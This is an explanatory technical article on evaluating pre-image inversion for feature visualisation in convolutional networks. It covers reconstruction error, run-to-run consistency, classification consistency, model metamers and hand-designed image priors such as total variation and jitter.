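# Evaluating feature visualisation by pre-image inversion in convolutional neural networks

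## What a pre-image is and what there is to evaluate

Feature visualisation techniques turn the numbers inside a neural network into pictures, so that people can see what the network has picked up from an image. One of these techniques, pre-image inversion, takes the numbers that one stage of a network computes from a photograph and searches for an image from which the network computes the same numbers. The resulting image depends on what information survives to that stage, but also on how the search runs and on what its designers assumed about photographs. An image with the right outlines and the wrong colours therefore suggests, but does not prove, that the outlines survive to that stage and the colours do not.

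Mahendran and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them*, applied the technique to the newest image networks of the time. Their longer follow-up, *Visualizing deep convolutional neural networks using natural pre-images* (2016), added several computational checks on the pictures and one with human viewers.

### From an image to a code

A digital image is a list of numbers, three per pixel for red, green and blue. AlexNet, the network used for most of the measurements in the 2016 study, takes images of 227 × 227 pixels, so its input is 154,587 numbers. A convolutional network passes this list through a series of layers, each of which computes a new list from the previous one.

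A convolutional layer does that computation by sliding a filter, which is a small grid of weights, across its input. At each position, the layer multiplies the weights by the values underneath and adds up the products. AlexNet's first layer has 96 filters, each 11 pixels wide, that move four pixels at a time. The outputs of one filter at all its positions form a channel, and a unit is the element that produces one of those outputs. Training adjusts the weights, in AlexNet's case using 1.2 million labelled photographs from the ImageNet collection.

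Simpler operations sit between the convolutions. A ReLU replaces every negative number with zero, and max-pooling keeps only the largest value in each small neighbourhood. Units in deeper layers depend on wider patches of the image (99 pixels across by AlexNet's third convolutional layer), and in the last few layers, the "fully connected" ones, every unit depends on the whole image. Two of these layers produce 4,096 numbers each, and the final one, fc8, produces 1,000, one for each category of object the network can recognise.

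An image's representation, or code, at a given layer is the list of numbers that the layer computes from the image. Hand-designed procedures also produce codes, such as the histogram of oriented gradients (HOG), which preceded learned features. HOG divides an image into small cells and measures how strongly the brightness changes in each of a set of directions within each cell. It then rescales these values against those of neighbouring cells to reduce the effect of overall contrast.

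### Why many images share one code

A pre-image of a code is any image whose code equals or nearly equals that code. The reference image, which is the photograph the code came from, is always a pre-image, and there are usually a great many others.

Part of the reason is that the code contains far fewer numbers than the image. AlexNet turns 154,587 numbers into 1,000. If it were a single linear map, inverting it would mean solving 1,000 equations for 154,587 unknowns, so the image could change in at least 153,587 independent directions without changing the code. These directions span the null space of the map. Real networks are not linear, but the argument partly carries over. Rossen's *Closed-Form Inversion of Backpropagation Networks* shows how for a network with one hidden layer. If an input gives the desired output, adding any vector from the null space of the first layer's weights leaves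 the output the same, because the first layer cancels that vector and later layers cannot restore it.

Comparing the number of values in an image and its code does not show whether the code has lost information. *Image Reconstruction as a Tool for Feature Analysis* (2025) gives the example of a non-convolutional version of CLIP, a network that links images with text. This version maps an image of 224 × 224 × 3 values to a code of 14 × 14 × 768 values, and both total 150,528. AlexNet's first layer outputs about 290,000 values, more than it receives. Codes this large could in principle preserve everything, but they may not, because a ReLU outputs zero whether its input was −1 or −50. Max-pooling over the values 3, 7, 1 and 2 also outputs 7 wherever the 7 was in the window, so its exact position is lost.

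An invariance is a change to the image that leaves the code the same. Designers want some invariances, because a network that recognises birds should not change its answer when the bird moves a little to the left or a cloud passes over. Comparing several pre-images of the same code helps to reveal its invariances, since the code does not record the differences between them. Any features they share may be what the code does record. Mahendran and Vedaldi ran several searches for the same code and compared the results. With a photograph of a spoonbill and a 16-layer network called VGG-VD, the pictures from a late convolutional layer (conv5_2) differed in the position of the bird's legs. The pictures from a fully connected layer (fc7) contained several copies of the bird, or of parts of it, in different places and sizes. This suggests that the fc7 code records the parts of a spoonbill but is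 fairly insensitive to their arrangement.

A pre-image reveals the network's invariances when it looks different from the reference image but has the same code. Likeness to the reference image is therefore the wrong standard for judging a pre-image, since a search that returned the reference image itself would match the code perfectly and reveal nothing about the invariances.

Some invariances are unwanted. *Inverting Neural Networks* (Pattichis, Janampa and colleagues, 2026) inverts small networks that classify handwritten digits, using a prescribed set of class probabilities as the target, with no reference image. One of its methods works backwards from the output layer by layer and adds a random null-space vector at each linear layer. The networks gave all the resulting images a probability of at least 0.9 for the intended digit. Images from a one-layer network looked a bit like digits,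 but those from networks with two or six layers looked like noise.

So an image can be a valid pre-image and still be useless to look at. Shu (2026) argues in the preprint *From Preimage Search To Source-Grounded Feature Inversion* that matching a code only picks out a set of images, and that the search's starting point, prior and path determine which one is selected. Shu instead drops the search and traces the code back through the network's operations as they were when it processed the reference image. This is a different problem, because the result no longer has to be an image with a matching code. Inversion, as used here, keeps the matching requirement and adds a preference for images that look like photographs.

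### The objective and the search

That preference is the natural-image prior. In its simplest form it is a penalty, written R(x), that is small when an image x has some property typical of photographs, such as neighbouring pixels that differ little. Write Φ(x) for the code of x, and Φ₀ for the target code, the one computed from the reference image. Mahendran and Vedaldi look for the image that minimises

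$$R(x) + C\,\frac{\lVert \Phi(x)-\Phi_0\rVert^2}{\lVert \Phi_0\rVert^2}$$

The fraction is the loss. Its numerator is the squared distance between the two codes, which is the sum of the squared differences between their entries. Its denominator, the squared norm of the target code, puts layers with large and small values on the same scale. A loss of 0 means an exact match, and an image whose code is all zeros has a loss of 1. The constant C sets the weight of the loss relative to the prior, so a larger C penalises a mismatch more and weakens the prior.

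The search is gradient descent, and it goes as follows.

1. Fill an image with random noise.
2. Run it through the network as far as the chosen layer, and read off its code.
3. Compute the objective, that is, C times the loss plus the prior's penalty.
4. Work out how the objective would respond to a small change in each pixel. Backpropagation does this for the loss, by passing derivatives from the chosen layer back down to the image; the derivatives of the prior come directly from the pixels.
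5. Shift every pixel slightly in the direction that lowers the objective, bring back any value that has left the permitted range, and return to step 2.

Inversion keeps the network's weights fixed and uses the derivatives to change the image, whereas training uses them to change the weights. Mahendran and Vedaldi run 300 rounds, which take a few seconds for a shallow layer and a few minutes for a deep one on an ordinary processor. Each step also carries over part of the previous steps, a standard technique called momentum. The search starts from noise, so the code is its only source of information about this particular photograph. Starting from noise also makes the results harder to interpret, because gradient descent only moves downhill from its current position. Two runs may end in different images because the code permits both, or because one of the runs got stuck.

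Activation maximisation, the other common way of making such pictures, looks for an image that excites one unit or channel as strongly as possible, so it has no reference image or code to match. Its loss replaces the squared distance with the negative of the chosen activation, divided by a scaling constant, so that lowering the loss raises the activation. The prior and the search procedure can stay the same.

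The main ingredients of pre-image inversion are older than the networks it is now used on. Williams (1986), in *Inverting a Connectionist Network Mapping by Back-Propagation of Error*, ran a small text-to-speech network in reverse, from sounds to spelling, by sending the error back to its inputs. Linden and Kindermann (1989), in *Inversion of multilayer nets*, noted that the answer is not unique and depends on the starting point. In computer vision, Weinzaepfel, Jégou and Pérez (2011), in *Reconstructing an image from its local descriptors*, rebuilt recognisable scenes from SIFT, a hand-designed description of small image patches. Vondrick and colleagues (2012), in *Inverting and Visualizing Features for Object Detection*, tried gradient descent on HOG with numerically estimated derivatives, got poor results and turned to other algorithms. Mahendran and Vedaldi later rewrote HOG as a convolutional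 network to get exact derivatives. With these and a prior, gradient descent worked.

### A two-pixel example

A simple example is a network that adds up the two pixels of an image, x₁ and x₂, so that the code is the single number x₁ + x₂. If the reference image is (2, 0), a bright pixel beside a dark one, the target code is 2. Every point on the line x₁ + x₂ = 2 is then a pre-image, including (2, 0) itself, (1, 1), (0.5, 1.5) and (−7, 9). The code is invariant to raising one pixel and lowering the other by the same amount.

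Without a prior, the search minimises (x₁ + x₂ − 2)²/4. The derivative is the same for both pixels, so every step moves them by the same amount and their difference never changes. A search that starts at (0.5, −0.3) ends at (1.4, 0.6), and one that starts at (−1, 0.6) ends at (0.2, 1.8). Both results match the code exactly, and the contrast between the two pixels is left over from the starting noise.

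Now add the prior x₁² + x₂², which favours values near zero. The objective becomes

$$x_1^2+x_2^2+C\,\frac{(x_1+x_2-2)^2}{4}$$

The objective is symmetric in the two pixels and has a single minimum, so the pixels are equal there. If t is their common value, the objective becomes 2t² + C(t − 1)². Its derivative, 4t + 2C(t − 1), is zero at t = C/(C + 2), which leaves a relative squared error of (t − 1)² = 4/(C + 2)². The results below are for three of the values of C that Mahendran and Vedaldi tried on AlexNet.

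| C | Each pixel | Code (target 2) | Relative squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.44 |
| 20 | 0.91 | 1.82 | 0.008 |
| 100 | 0.98 | 1.96 | 0.0004 |

At C = 1 the prior dominates, and the code is far from that of the reference image. At C = 100 the codes match almost perfectly and the starting noise no longer matters, but the picture has two equal greys where the reference image had a bright pixel and a dark one. The code fixes only the sum of the two pixels. Their equality comes entirely from the prior, so it isn't evidence that the code records two equal pixels.

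The error can be small even when the prior strongly influences the pre-image. If we replace the prior with (x₁ − x₂)², which penalises differences between neighbours, the minimum lies at exactly (1, 1) for every positive C. The error is then zero, although the prior determines everything about the pre-image that the code does not.

In activation maximisation on the same two pixels, only the prior stops the image from growing without limit. With the first prior and a scaling constant of 1, the objective is x₁² + x₂² − C(x₁ + x₂), which is minimised when each pixel equals C/2. Each pixel's value is therefore 0.5 at C = 1 and 50 at C = 100, and it keeps growing with C. In inversion, by contrast, the target code keeps the pixels' sum near 2 once C is large.

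In real networks, the pre-images do not lie along a straight line, and the search may stop before reaching one, so the numbers in the table can't be used to estimate the size of the error to expect from AlexNet.

### Three questions for evaluation

One thing to evaluate is whether the image matches the code. The loss measures this as the reconstruction error, but the error is hard to interpret without something to compare it with, because the distance between two codes can be very different from the distance between their images. The noise-like digit images showed that very different images can have similar codes. *Readout Representation* (Onoo, Nagano and Kamitani, 2025) found that similar images can also be recovered from very different codes. The study added noise to the codes of photographs before inverting them. In the lower and middle layers of VGG19, a convolutional network, the search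 still recovered the photograph to within a correlation distance of 0.1 (one minus the correlation between the two images) after the noise had moved the code by 0.7 on the same kind of scale. An image can therefore be a good reconstruction of the photograph even when its code matches the target poorly.

One can calculate how much of a two-pixel picture comes from the prior, but with a photograph one has to vary the prior and see what changes, or find something in the picture that the code could not have supplied. *Visualizing Object Detection Features* (2015) contains a clear example of such a detail. HOG stores the directions of edges and no colours, yet one of the inversion methods tested there often coloured grass and sky correctly, because it had learned from photographs which colours tend to accompany which HOG patterns. The green is a good guess about the scene, but a viewer could easily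 mistake it for something that HOG records.

A pre-image can be judged by what people learn from it. Pre-images are made for human viewers, who may draw the wrong conclusion about the layer even when the match is close and the prior is well understood. A stronger prior may make the picture easier to read but a worse match to the code. Mahendran and Vedaldi asked people which of two inversions had content that was "more easily understood". This measures how legible a picture seems, but not whether viewers can correctly say what the layer kept.

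## Does the image reproduce the code, and do repeated runs agree?

Pre-image inversion searches for an image whose code matches a target code, so Mahendran and Vedaldi began their 2016 evaluation by measuring how far each pre-image's code was from the target. They also tested whether searches from different starting noise got equally close, and whether the network put the pre-image in the same class as the reference image. None of these tests compares how the two images look, because a valid pre-image can look quite different from the reference image.

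Comparing pixels would also rank some blurry inversions above more detailed ones. In *Visualizing Object Detection Features*, Vondrick and colleagues scored four ways of inverting HOG by correlating the pixels of each inversion with those of the original. The method with the highest average, 0.671, builds an object detector from the code and averages the patches of other photographs that the detector scores highest, which produced blurry pictures. A direct search for an image with a matching code recovered finer detail, along with some noise, but had the lowest average, 0.620.

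### Reconstruction error

The reconstruction error is the loss from the search objective, computed on the finished image. Mahendran and Vedaldi first measured it on hand-designed codes, using the first 100 photographs of ImageNet's 2012 validation set and C = 100.

| Code | Inversion method | Mean error | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| HOG | HOGgles | 60.1% | ±2.3 |
| HOG | Mahendran and Vedaldi | 36.6% | ±3.4 |
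| HOG with bilinear binning | Mahendran and Vedaldi | 11.6% | ±0.9 |
| Dense SIFT | Mahendran and Vedaldi | 9.4% | ±1.7 |

HOGgles, by Vondrick and colleagues, uses a learned dictionary of small image patterns, each paired with a HOG pattern. It expresses the code as a mixture of the HOG patterns and outputs the same mixture of the image patterns. This takes two or three seconds, against a minute for Mahendran and Vedaldi's search. The table's comparison is a little unfair to HOGgles, because the search directly lowers the quantity being compared, while HOGgles never recomputes HOG from the picture it is making. The gap between 60.1% and 36.6% is good evidence that the search finds better matches, but much weaker evidence that its pictures are more informative.

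Standard HOG assigns the brightness change at each pixel entirely to one of 18 directions. Bilinear binning makes a small change, splitting it between the two nearest directions, as SIFT does. With this change, the error fell by about two thirds, probably because a slightly rotated edge usually stays in the same bin in standard HOG, so the code does not change and the search cannot use the derivatives to correct the edge's angle.

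Dense SIFT, which computes SIFT on a regular grid, had an error close to that of bilinear HOG, but its reconstructions were far more detailed. Mahendran and Vedaldi attribute this to HOG's stronger contrast normalisation, which discards more of the image. The error therefore measures how well the search matched the code, so two codes can have similar errors even if one retains much more of the photograph.

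Mahendran and Vedaldi inverted every layer of AlexNet for the same 100 photographs, none of which the network had seen in training, with C set to 1, 20, 100 or 300. With a large enough C, they could keep the average error at 10–20%, even in the deepest layers. They concluded that convolutional networks are not much harder to invert than HOG.

An error of 10% is a looser match than it sounds, because the formula squares the distance. Taking square roots, a typical error of 10% to 20% puts the pre-image's code at a distance from the target of about 32% to 45% of the target's length.

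### Choosing what to divide by

In their 2014 paper, Mahendran and Vedaldi gave different figures for the same comparison on HOG: 66.2% for HOGgles and 28.1% for their own method. There they divided the unsquared distance between the codes by the average distance between the codes of the 100 test photographs. They argued that a distance has no meaning by itself, since 0.1 may be very large if all photographs have nearly the same code, and even 100,000 may be small if their codes are far apart.

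The 2016 formula divides by the squared length of the target code, which doesn't measure how far apart the codes of different photographs are. Suppose that two photographs have the codes (10, 3) and (10, 1), and that a search for the first one ends at an image with the code (10, 2), halfway between them. The error of this image is 1/2, or 50%, by the 2014 formula. It is only 1/109, or 0.9%, by the 2016 formula, because the first entry is large in every code and makes the denominator large. The second photograph would have an error of only 3.7% by the 2016 formula if it were treated as a reconstruction of the first.

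However, the change of formula does not fully explain the difference between the two sets of figures. Between the papers, the error of HOGgles fell from 66.2% to 60.1%, while that of Mahendran and Vedaldi's method rose from 28.1% to 36.6%. If both papers ran HOGgles in the same way, its two figures give a rough conversion between the scales, and 28.1% on the old scale should have become about 11% on the new one, or about 26% without the squaring. The 2016 search therefore probably matched HOG less closely than the 2014 search. Mahendran and Vedaldi had also changed the prior, its weight and the descent algorithm, and any of these changes could be responsible.

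Their conclusion about convolutional networks holds under either formula. In the 2014 paper, at the prior strength chosen for each layer, AlexNet's average errors ranged from 8.5% to 25.7%, all below the 28.1% for HOG.

Under either formula, the error is not a good way to rank layers by how much of the photograph they preserve. With the weakest prior in the 2014 paper, the average error was 10.0% at AlexNet's first convolutional layer and 5.3% at fc8, the last layer. Yet inversions of the first layer are almost photographic, while those of fc8 contain only some recognisable elements of the scene. A low error is easier to achieve at fc8 because the search adjusts the same pixels in both cases but has to match only 1,000 numbers there, compared with about 290,000 at the first layer.

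A low error doesn't guarantee a recognisable picture. When Mahendran and Vedaldi weakened the prior considerably, the inversions of deep layers still matched the code very accurately but had "barely any resemblance to a natural image".

### Agreement between runs

Mahendran and Vedaldi ran 24 searches from different noise for each of 24 photographs to check that differences between runs came from the network's invariances rather than from stuck searches. They computed the standard deviation of the 24 errors for each photograph, then averaged it over the photographs. This average was about 0.02 or less for every value of C except 1. With a standard deviation of 0.02, if the average error were 0.15, most runs would fall between roughly 0.13 and 0.17. The spread would have been wider if some searches had got badly stuck.

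This test compares only the errors, not the images. In the two-pixel example, searches without a prior ended at (1.4, 0.6) and (0.2, 1.8). Both have zero error, so the spread in error is zero, although one image is brighter on the left and the other on the right. The spread would also be zero if every run returned the same image, or if every run missed the target by the same amount.

Two runs with equal errors can still produce different codes. If two codes each have an error of 10% but lie on directly opposite sides of the target, they are twice as far from each other as from the target. The squared distance between them is then four times as large, or 40% of the target's squared length. If the two mismatches point in unrelated directions, the figure is about 20%. This matters when inferring invariances from the images. When two inversions show the spoonbill's legs in different positions,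 the code may be insensitive to the position of the legs, or it may record the position and the two runs may have reproduced it incorrectly in different ways. Distinguishing these cases requires measuring the distance between the codes of the two pre-images, which the standard deviation of their errors does not give.

Some of Mahendran and Vedaldi's most striking pictures of invariance use C = 1, the setting that the tests support least. They chose it for the pictures from AlexNet's fully connected layers because a strong prior makes those pictures easier to read. They could not rely on a small spread of errors for these layers, so they appealed to classification consistency instead. They also used C = 1 for the fc7 pictures with several copies of the spoonbill, but those pictures came from VGG-VD, and the measurements are for AlexNet.

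Starting the search from another photograph shows more clearly how much the starting point can matter. *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations* (2019) took a source photograph and changed it until its code was close to that of a different, target photograph. With a standard ImageNet network, the result often still looked more like the source. With an adversarially trained network, which learns from images deliberately altered to mislead it, the result resembled the target in its main features. For a standard network, then, an image can match the target code while keeping much of the appearance of the starting image, which in ordinary inversion is noise.

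*Understanding Invariance via Feedforward Inversion of Discriminatively Trained Classifiers* (2021) lists this strong dependence on the starting point as a drawback of Mahendran and Vedaldi's method. In *Do Invariances in Deep Neural Networks Align with Human Perception?* (2021), different starting images and priors gave different reconstructions of the same photograph, all with codes close to the target. The choice of loss function, including the prior, had a large effect on the pictures. The starting image, however, had no significant effect on the paper's measure of how far people share a network's invariances. One starting point per photograph may therefore be enough for averages over many images, but interpreting a single picture requires several.

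*Understanding Transformer-Based Vision Models via Modular Feature Inversion* (2024) describes the standard alternative to a search, which is to train a second network to turn codes back into images by minimising the squared difference between its output and the original pixels. Once trained, this network returns the same image for the same code on every run, so we can't learn anything about the code from the agreement between runs. Mahendran and Vedaldi warn that the network may return an average of the possible pre-images. Such an average need not be a pre-image itself. For example, if the code is the larger of two pixel values, (2, 0) and (0, 2) both have the code 2, but their average, (1, 1), has the code 1.

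### Measuring how much the pre-images differ

*Visualizing Object Detection Features*, by Vondrick and colleagues, describes an algorithm that produces varied inversions of the same code. It finds one inversion, then searches for another that also fits the code, with a penalty for resembling the first. The penalty can apply to the whole picture, its average colour, its edges or a chosen region. They tested the method on the output of AlexNet's last convolutional stage (pool5), using 2,000 image windows that contained objects, and compared pairs of inversions in two ways.

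One evaluation compares the distance between the codes of the two inversions with the distance between the images. The image distance is measured in Lab, a colour space in which equal distances correspond to roughly equal visible differences. For a given distance between codes, a larger Lab distance is better, because the images look more different while their codes are equally far apart. This evaluation includes the distance between pre-images, which the 2016 consistency test lacks. However, it leaves out the target, and two inversions can have similar codes that are both far from the target.

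The other comparison brings the target back in. If x₁ and x₂ are the first and second inversions, the ratio is

$$r=\frac{\lVert \Phi(x_2)-\Phi_0\rVert}{\lVert \Phi(x_1)-\Phi_0\rVert}$$

At r = 1 the second inversion is as close to the target code as the first, and at r = 2 it is twice as far away. Vondrick and colleagues plotted r against the Lab distance to look for pairs with r near 1 but very different colours. Because r is relative, two inversions that both match the code badly can also have r = 1, so the reconstruction error should be reported with it.

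These measurements showed weaknesses in two simpler ways to get variety. Adding random noise to the code before inverting it often gave nearly identical pictures. Banning the dictionary patterns used in the first inversion gave different pictures, but their codes matched poorly. The penalty on similar average colour did best, with the largest Lab distances for the same distance between codes.

That result partly reflects the choice of measure. Lab distance adds up colour differences over the whole picture, and the penalty on average colour produces such differences. In a picture of 10,000 pixels, a faint tint that moves every pixel by 5 units gives a distance of 500. Moving a bird's leg might change 50 pixels by 60 units, which gives a distance of about 424. The tint scores higher, even though the moved leg is better evidence of what the network ignores. Vondrick and colleagues found that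 the penalty on edges could produce inversions with shifted outlines, and that these differences were easier to see by eye than in the scores.

### Classification consistency

It isn't obvious whether an error of 10% or 20% is small enough, so Mahendran and Vedaldi checked whether AlexNet gave each pre-image the same class label as its reference image, as it would for a perfect reconstruction. With a suitable C for each layer, more than 80% of the labels matched in most cases, and even some very odd-looking inversions of deep layers kept the same label.

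AlexNet chooses among 1,000 classes, so agreement of 0.8 is far above chance. The remaining mismatch usually leaves the network's predicted class unchanged, but one pre-image in five changes class.

Beyond that, the test adds little, because the network that assigns the label is the same one the search inverted. The later layers receive only the code from the chosen layer, so two images with the same code there must get the same label, even if one looks like a fox and the other like static. At fc8 the code is itself the list of class scores, so matching the code and keeping the label are almost the same task.

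An image can also easily pass the classification consistency test without closely matching the reference code. A photograph of a different red fox would normally get the right label, although its code could be far from that of the reference image. Classification consistency helps determine whether a known mismatch affects the network's decision, but it cannot replace measuring the mismatch.

### A match better than chance

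Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) set stricter conditions in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*. They made model metamers, images that start as noise and are adjusted to match a network's code for a photograph, normally without any prior. They planned to show these images to people, and a person's failure to recognise one would mean little if the search had failed to match the code. They therefore discarded every image that did not meet explicit criteria.

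Feather and colleagues also ran the search for longer, using 24,000 steps per metamer against about 300 in the 2016 study, and halved the largest permitted step every 3,000 steps. When the search starts from noise, many outputs of a ReLU layer are zero. The derivative there is also zero, so the gradient gives no direction for raising them. They therefore treated the derivative of the ReLU as 1 everywhere at the layer they were matching.

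To pass, a metamer's code had to match that of the photograph better than chance on three measures. For each measure, they built a null distribution by comparing the codes of 1,000,000 random pairs of training images, and the metamer's value had to fall outside it. The measures were the squared Pearson correlation between the two codes, the Spearman correlation, which uses only the rank order of the values, and the signal-to-noise ratio in decibels:

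$$\mathrm{SNR}=10\log_{10}\frac{\lVert \Phi_0\rVert^2}{\lVert \Phi(x)-\Phi_0\rVert^2}$$

The fraction is the reciprocal of Mahendran and Vedaldi's 2016 error, so an error of 20% is about 7 dB, 10% is 10 dB and 1% is 20 dB. Feather and colleagues add a comparison with random pairs. In the earlier example, the image with code (10, 2) scores 20.4 dB as a match for (10, 3), but the unrelated photograph scores 14.4 dB, so the match is less impressive than its score alone suggests.

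The measures also detect different failures. If a search reproduced every value in the code at half its correct size, the Pearson and Spearman correlations would both be 1, but the signal-to-noise ratio would be only 6 dB. A few very large values can dominate the signal-to-noise ratio and the Pearson correlation, but not the Spearman correlation.

The 2016 study gives no figures for random pairs, so we can't tell how many of its pre-images would have passed. The 2014 figures give a partial answer. On their scale, the average pair of test photographs is at 100%, and AlexNet inversions were much closer to their targets, at 8.5–25.7%. But beating the average pair is much easier than falling outside the range of a million pairs, some of which will be very similar photographs.

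Feather and colleagues' second criterion was that the network must put the metamer and the photograph in the same one of 16 broad categories, such as dog or boat. This is more lenient than requiring the same one of AlexNet's 1,000 classes. Very few images passed the first criterion but failed this one, and Feather and colleagues suggest that future studies could leave it out. The result supports the argument that a close match at one layer almost guarantees the same class.

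A close match at one stage also produces a close match at every later stage, but generally not at earlier ones. In some networks, connections let part of the signal bypass a stage. Matching the code inside that stage would leave the bypassing signal free to differ, so Feather and colleagues matched codes only where the branches rejoin.

The matches were generally good, with correlations close to 1, and the remaining variation in quality did not predict which metamers people could recognise. Adding a prior to the search could make the criteria hard to meet. With the strongest smoothness prior, only 2 of 400 metamers from AlexNet's first ReLU stage passed.

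Passing the criteria does not show how well a set of metamers represents all the images with that code. Feather and colleagues point out that their search may not sample those images evenly. Even if 24 successful runs produce images that look alike, they could all come from one small part of the full set.

### Results on later networks

A brief literature search found no study that repeated all three 2016 tests on a network newer than VGG-16. Feather and colleagues applied their criteria to several newer networks, including ResNet50, a deeper convolutional network, but mainly to screen images for other experiments.

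The nearest equivalent is *FeatInv* (Neukirch, Vielhaben and Strodthoff, 2025), which inverts ResNet50, ConvNeXt (a more modern convolutional network) and SwinV2 (a vision transformer), each from the last layer that still records where things are in the image. It trains an image generator to turn codes into realistic pictures, rather than searching for a matching image. The test used 10,000 ImageNet photographs, ten from each class.

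| Network | Cosine similarity of codes | Same top class | Original top class among the new top five |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 0.40 | 63% | 87% |
| ConvNeXt | 0.61 | 76% | 94% |
| SwinV2 | 0.57 | 81% | 95% |

Cosine similarity compares the directions of two codes and ignores their lengths. A value of 1 means the directions are the same. Neukirch and colleagues computed it at each position in the image and took the median. They regard values of about 0.6 as very good alignment, but these are poor matches on the 2016 scale. If the cosine similarity is c, the squared distance between the codes is at least 1 − c² times the target's squared length, whatever the length of the other code. At a position with the median similarity, this relative error is therefore at least 84% for ResNet50, 63% for ConvNeXt and 68% for SwinV2. Most of the pictures still keep their class, which confirms that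 the classification test is loose.

Neukirch and colleagues also had each network classify the pictures made from the other networks' codes, which avoids relying on a network's classification of its own inversions. For pictures made from ResNet50's codes, the top class stayed the same 63% of the time when classified by ResNet50, 60% by ConvNeXt and 65% by SwinV2. For pictures made from SwinV2's codes, the figures were 77%, 79% and 81% respectively. The class evidently survives in a form that other networks can use. This must be partly due to the generator, which had learned what objects look like from a large number of photographs. In tests by Feather and colleagues, other networks generally could not recognise metamers from the late stages of a standard ResNet50, which were made without such a generator.

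## Hand-designed image priors and their measured effect

The natural-image prior in Mahendran and Vedaldi's 2016 study combines three assumptions: pixel values stay within a normal range, neighbouring pixels are similar, and a good match remains good after a shift of a few pixels. They wrote each assumption by hand as a short formula, whereas some later priors are learned from collections of photographs. Because the formulas are short, one can work out which images they favour, and so what they could have added to a picture.

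### Why restrict the search to photographs?

Mahendran and Vedaldi give two reasons for using a prior. One is that training shapes a network's response to photographs but leaves its response to other images largely unconstrained. Ulyanov, Vedaldi and Lempitsky (2017) likewise write in *Deep Image Prior* that the network's behaviour on non-natural images is "in principle unspecified", so such images can drive it arbitrarily. An image of static may share a code with a photograph of a fox only by an accident of the weights. Mahendran and Vedaldi also see comparatively little interest in how these networks respond to other images, because people use them on photographs.

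The other reason is that a classifier discards a lot of low-level detail that doesn't affect the class. Viewers need some of that detail to make sense of a picture, and Mahendran and Vedaldi propose to "partially recover" it by restricting the search to natural images. "Recover" overstates this, since the prior can only fill in detail that fits its assumptions.

Whether the first reason is a good one depends on the question. Static-like pre-images are irrelevant to what a layer keeps from photographs, but they are the main finding if the question is which images the network confuses, and a prior would then hide them. The argument also assumes that the fine patterns a prior removes play no part in how the network handles photographs. Mahendran and Vedaldi consider the noise that fools networks very unlikely to occur in natural images. *Feature Visualization*, an essay on activation maximisation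 by Explainable Intelligent Systems, objects that nobody has conclusively proven this kind of claim. Photographs contain fine texture too, and a classifier might use it.

Nobody can write down the set of natural images, so Mahendran and Vedaldi use simple properties that photographs have. Many other images also have these properties, including a blank image, which their formulas don't penalise.

### Bounded pixel values

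The search measures pixel values from the average of the training photographs, so a value of zero stands for the average colour. Each pixel p has three such values, and ‖x_p‖ is the square root of the sum of their squares. With N pixels in the image, the range penalty is

$$R_\alpha(x)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{p}\left(\frac{\lVert x_p\rVert}{B}\right)^{\alpha},\qquad \alpha=6,\quad B=80$$

B is the typical size of a pixel in a photograph. In the sum, a pixel of size B counts as 1, one of size B/2 as 1/64, and one of size 2B as 64. The exponent of 6 therefore makes the penalty almost flat for ordinary values and very steep above them. No pixel may exceed a hard limit of 2B. This limit is not enough on its own, because when Mahendran and Vedaldi used it without the penalty, pixel values tended to cluster at the extremes.

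Some networks need this penalty because their normalisation layers cancel changes in overall contrast. The code then contains almost no information about the image's range of pixel values, so without the penalty the search could stretch that range a long way and still match the code.

In their 2014 paper, Mahendran and Vedaldi applied the sixth power to the red, green and blue values separately. They later noted that this might slightly bias the colours. The 2014 formula penalised a pixel with all of its size in one channel nine times as much as an equally large pixel spread evenly over all three, so it favoured greys over saturated colours. The 2016 formula gives both pixels the same penalty.

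### Total variation

Total variation penalises differences between neighbouring pixels. Write d→ for the difference between a pixel and its right-hand neighbour, and d↓ for the difference between it and the pixel below. The penalty is

$$R_{TV}(x)=\frac{1}{N\,V^{\beta}}\sum_{p}\left(d_{\rightarrow}(p)^2+d_{\downarrow}(p)^2\right)^{\beta/2}$$

The sum also runs over the three colour channels. V is the typical size of the differences in an image. Mahendran and Vedaldi set V to B/6.5, or about 12.

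The exponent β determines whether the penalty is larger for one sharp edge or for a gradual change of the same height. For example, a row of pixels can rise from 0 to 10 in a single jump or in ten equal steps. Without constants, the penalties are as follows.

| β | One jump of 10 | Ten steps of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.2 | 10 |
| 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 100 | 10 |

Standard total variation uses β = 1, and with this value the inversions contained isolated "spikes", pixels much brighter or darker than their surroundings. They appear because pooling and strides leave the code with information about the image at scattered sample points and little in between. Suppose the code requires a value of 10 at one point and doesn't constrain the pixels around it. At β = 1, a sharp rise and a gradual one have the same penalty along any line. In two dimensions, though, the penalty for raising a disc by 10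 is roughly 10 times the disc's circumference, so the smallest disc has the lowest penalty and the search raises a single pixel.

At β = 2 the sharp jump is heavily penalised, so the search spreads the change over the surrounding pixels and the spike disappears. The search also spreads out real edges, which are sharp jumps too, and this blurs the picture. Mahendran and Vedaldi tried β values of 1, 1.5 and 2, and made 2 the default. Both higher values removed the spikes but gave blurrier images than β = 1.

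Mahendran and Vedaldi chose this exponent to remove the spikes, although it makes the prior a worse description of photographs. Photographs consist largely of smooth areas separated by sharp edges, and exponents below 1 often match their statistics better, but Mahendran and Vedaldi point out that such exponents make the spikes worse.

In *Understanding Regularization to Visualize Convolutional Neural Networks*, Baust, Ludwig and colleagues (2018) show that a β = 2 penalty is equivalent to blurring the whole image slightly after every step of the search. The blurring accumulates because each step also blurs what earlier steps added. In *Feature Visualization*, a guide to activation maximisation, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) criticise smoothness penalties in general for discouraging real edges along with noise.

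Total variation accounts for most of the improvement from hand-designed priors. *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (2016) reports that activation maximisation without any prior gives unrecognisable images full of fine patterns, while total variation alone gives fairly good ones. The total variation result comes from preliminary experiments whose data the paper does not show.

### Jitter

The third assumption has no penalty of its own. It changes the loss, so that the search matches the code of a randomly shifted copy of the image:

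$$\min_x\; R_\alpha(x)+R_{TV}(x)+C\,\mathbb{E}_\tau\!\left[\frac{\lVert \Phi(\mathrm{shift}_\tau(x))-\Phi_0\rVert^2}{\lVert\Phi_0\rVert^2}\right]$$

Here τ is a random horizontal and vertical shift, and 𝔼 is the average over all permitted shifts. Computing that average would be slow, so the search draws one new shift at each step.

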